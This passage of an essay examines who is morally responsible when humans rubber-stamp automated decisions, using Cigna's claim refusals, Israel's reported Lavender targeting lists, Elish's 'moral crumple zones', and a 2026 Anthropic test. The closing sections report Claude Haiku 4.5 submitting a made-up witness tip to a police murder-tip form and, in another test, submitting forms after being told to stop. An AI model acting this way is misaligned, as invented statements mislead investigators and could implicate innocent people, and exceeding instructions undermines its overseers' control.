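Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator said doctors who rubber-stamped a computer's output would find it hard to comply.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine tests. It called the description of the system as letting doctors refuse claims without examining them "incorrect", but declined to explain further. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care, so the only question was who paid. The evidence against its account is strong. Former Cigna doctors described the clicking, a company spreadsheet recorded the totals, and Alan Muney, the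 executive whose team designed the system, said openly that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases.

By May 2023 a congressional committee and regulators had begun questioning Cigna about the system (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023, *Congressional Committee, Regulators Question Cigna System That Lets Its Doctors Deny Claims*). Another Cigna medical director, Day, later described a different part of the company's work, checking cases that nurses had flagged for refusal. According to the account republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group, the company wanted her to work faster and might fire her if she didn't. If that is accurate, even a Cigna doctor who wanted to read the files could find it difficult.

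The doctor signed the refusal of van Terheyden's claim, but she seems to have decided nothing about him. The people who drew up the list had decided which tests Cigna would pay for and with which diagnoses. In 2014 they considered adding a test for nerve damage. Cigna estimated in a presentation that this would mean refusing more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and would save about $2.4 million. It acknowledged that customers would have a "negative" experience, and it added the test.

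Those officials authored the refusals in the same sense that Biden, if he approved the standards for clemency, authored the pardons that met them. They wanted claims of a certain kind refused, and this was one. The letter implied that a doctor had judged whether van Terheyden needed the test, but nobody had, so the medical opinion had no author.

If a doctor had considered van Terheyden's case from the start, the decision might not have been any better. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. That decision had an author, but it was absurd, since the test was meant to find out whether he had a deficiency. An independent reviewer later overruled it and Cigna paid. But Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal, so the officials who designed the process could expect almost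 all of these refusals to stand without anyone having considered them.

### Twenty seconds for each target

+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) makes much graver claims about rapid approval. The investigation, published jointly with the Israeli outlet Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. They described a program called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as possible targets.

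According to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the program's choices by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90 per cent were right. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he checked only that the target was a man. This could catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but not a man who had been given a militant's old phone.

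Israel's military, the IDF, rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. The directives could require analysts to make an independent examination even if, in practice, officers spent twenty seconds on it. But the accounts also conflict, because the officers said that commanders had approved the shortcut.

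They also conflict about the program itself. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. He said that the army had used it in 2021, and that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army uses nothing that predicts who is a militant. But the lecture doesn't show how carefully anyone checked names after October 2023. The only evidence about that comes from the officers, who were anonymous, though several of them described the same practice from experience.

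*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that if the checks were this brief, the likely reasons were fatigue, pressure to produce targets and automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine reports. The officers said their superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. They also told +972 Magazine that by the spring of 2024 the army had stopped producing low-ranking targets in bulk for attacks on homes, partly because of American pressure. In a later NZ Herald report based on more than a dozen interviews, some people still argued that automation had made it easier to generate targets quickly, and that this had helped the army to accept more civilian deaths.

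If the officers' account is true, the officer with twenty seconds knew more than the reviewer in case C, who didn't know that he was destroying anything of value. The officer may not have known whether a particular name was a mistake, but he knew that he was helping to have a man bombed in his home and that about one name in ten was wrong. He was therefore an author of the attack, even though his check added nothing to it.

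The commanders who adopted the lists would also be authors, with a fuller view of what they were approving. One source said that the army treated mistakes "statistically". A person who decides to accept a known rate of error can't later call each wrongly marked man an unforeseeable accident. Of a hundred men on such a list, the commanders would have expected about ten not to be militants. They wouldn't have known which ten, but they would still be authors, like the woman who drops bricks into a crowded street without knowing whom she will hit.

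If the army's account is true, analysts examined each target and reached their own conclusions, so the deaths that followed were the acts of people who had considered them. The dispute about Lavender is therefore partly about who the moral authors were, but it is implausible on either account that there were none.

### The nearest human

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the blame despite having had little control over the failure. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and, with it, the people who designed and managed the system.

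One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft stalled. As the nose rose further, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and gave less attention to the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun replacing, though not yet on this aircraft.

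The rules made the same result likely. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the aircraft still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

Her account of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is similar. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and within two weeks a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had kept the plant running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

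Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. Operators aren't always blamed, either. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 sometimes gave a dose but indicated that it hadn't, so the technician gave another. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents, so it shows that the wrong person can be blamed but not how often this happens.

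The approvers in this section fit her idea to different degrees. The pilots had about four minutes and contradictory alarms. A Cigna doctor could have opened a file at any time, though her monthly scorecard recorded how many claims she had cleared. The testers in Anthropic's trial could all have read one line of text, but about six in seven approved the dangerous command.

A tester is not excused merely because nearly everyone else did the same. If six drivers in seven speed past a school, each of them is still speeding. But when most competent people who attempt a task fail, its design explains the failures better than anything about the individuals. This matters more for judging the designer than the approver, because a designer who has seen the figures can predict that the approvals will fail.

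### Is the designer the author?

Finding the right person to blame doesn't always identify an author for the harm. When the nearest human isn't the author, the designer or manager may be, as at Cigna, where officials wanted certain claims refused and built a process to refuse them. The managers at Three Mile Island neglected a pipe and deserve a good deal of blame for it, but they wanted to keep the plant running and had no plan that included a meltdown, so they were responsible as authors for the neglect but not for the accident.

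The manager in case C comes somewhere between them. Suppose she set up her queue in 2025, believing that a human check would catch most mistakes. She was too hopeful, but when a reviewer let through the deletion of the only copies, that was no more her deed than his. Suppose instead that she set it up this autumn, after reading that people who had already seen fifty requests stopped about one dangerous command in twenty. She can no longer say that she expected the reviewer to stop such commands. If she keeps the button anyway because customers like to hear that a human approves everything, she is falsely reassuring them. If she keeps it to have someone to dismiss when records disappear, she has built a moral crumple zone on purpose, and what happens to the reviewer is her doing.

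Even then she isn't the author of the deletion unless she wanted records of that kind deleted or knowingly accepted their loss to keep the queue fast. The second is probably common. A manager who has worked out that checking properly would cost more than the lost records are worth has made the same sort of decision as the commanders who, according to the officers, accepted one wrong name in ten, though with far less at stake.

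Responsibility can also be spread so widely in an organisation that everyone can point to someone else. A former Cigna official who helped to conceive the claims system said that some executives had wondered whether it was legal. "We sent the idea to legal," he explained, "and they sent it back saying it was OK." The lawyers' approval may have covered only whether the system was lawful, but he seems to have treated it as settling whether Cigna should use the system. The refusals depended on both the officials and the doctors, and the lawyers' approval did not reduce the responsibility of either group.

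### A tip that nobody approved

In each of these systems, a human could at least say no. On 18 July 2026, an AI model did something that no human had approved.

In an automated test by Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the model as recalling "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and reports that it asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The model had seen nobody, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the page didn't describe a suspect. The model left the name and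 contact fields blank.

The tip did not harm the murder investigation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), it was marked as spam in the site's records and had never reached the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended behaviour and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. The police objected anyway, because an AI system had presented a made-up tip as though it came from someone who knew about a killing.

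Anthropic's staff had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive". They hadn't ruled out submitting forms, but that didn't authorise the tip, because a list of prohibitions doesn't permit everything it leaves out. A house-sitter who is told not to smoke or hold parties has no authority to sell the piano. A false statement to murder detectives is also arguably destructive, since it could waste their time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

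In a different test, Anthropic had told the same model to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times, expecting another confirmation page. Submitting the form was plainly outside its instructions. With the police tip, the staff had not thought about the matter, much as the honest seller in case B had not thought about how her agent would handle questions about damp.

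Anthropic's staff certainly authored the test. They let a model perform tasks on live websites that it picked at random, and anyone who does that can expect it to send some forms to strangers. They were careless not to forbid this, and they owed the police an explanation. But they didn't know about the model's tip and had no use for it. If a member of staff had invented a witness, we would call it a lie and want to know the motive. The staff had no such motive here, because none of them wanted detectives to believe anything.

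Judging by the record of the model's actions, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis could change this view. If that is right, the model wasn't lying either. Even if it did in some sense aim to deceive, it would be a moral author only if it understood what a false tip would mean to detectives and a grieving family, and could have held back for reasons of its own. Nothing in the record of this case shows that it met these conditions. The tip therefore seems to have had no moral author, though it had a cause and a company must answer for it.

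The delay in reporting it is a different matter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the dates from the police statement. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, seventy-two days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the whole delay "unacceptable". Nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to report for the first seventy-two days, so their fault in that period was not checking. People there knew about the tip during the last nine days and were responsible for how they used that time, whether they spent it investigating or hesitating.

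A human approval would not necessarily have given the tip an author. Suppose an employee had been clicking through the model's forms that night and had reached this one after fifty others. Going by the trial, she would very probably have approved it. The police could then have asked for her by name, but if she hadn't read the form, she would not have been lying.
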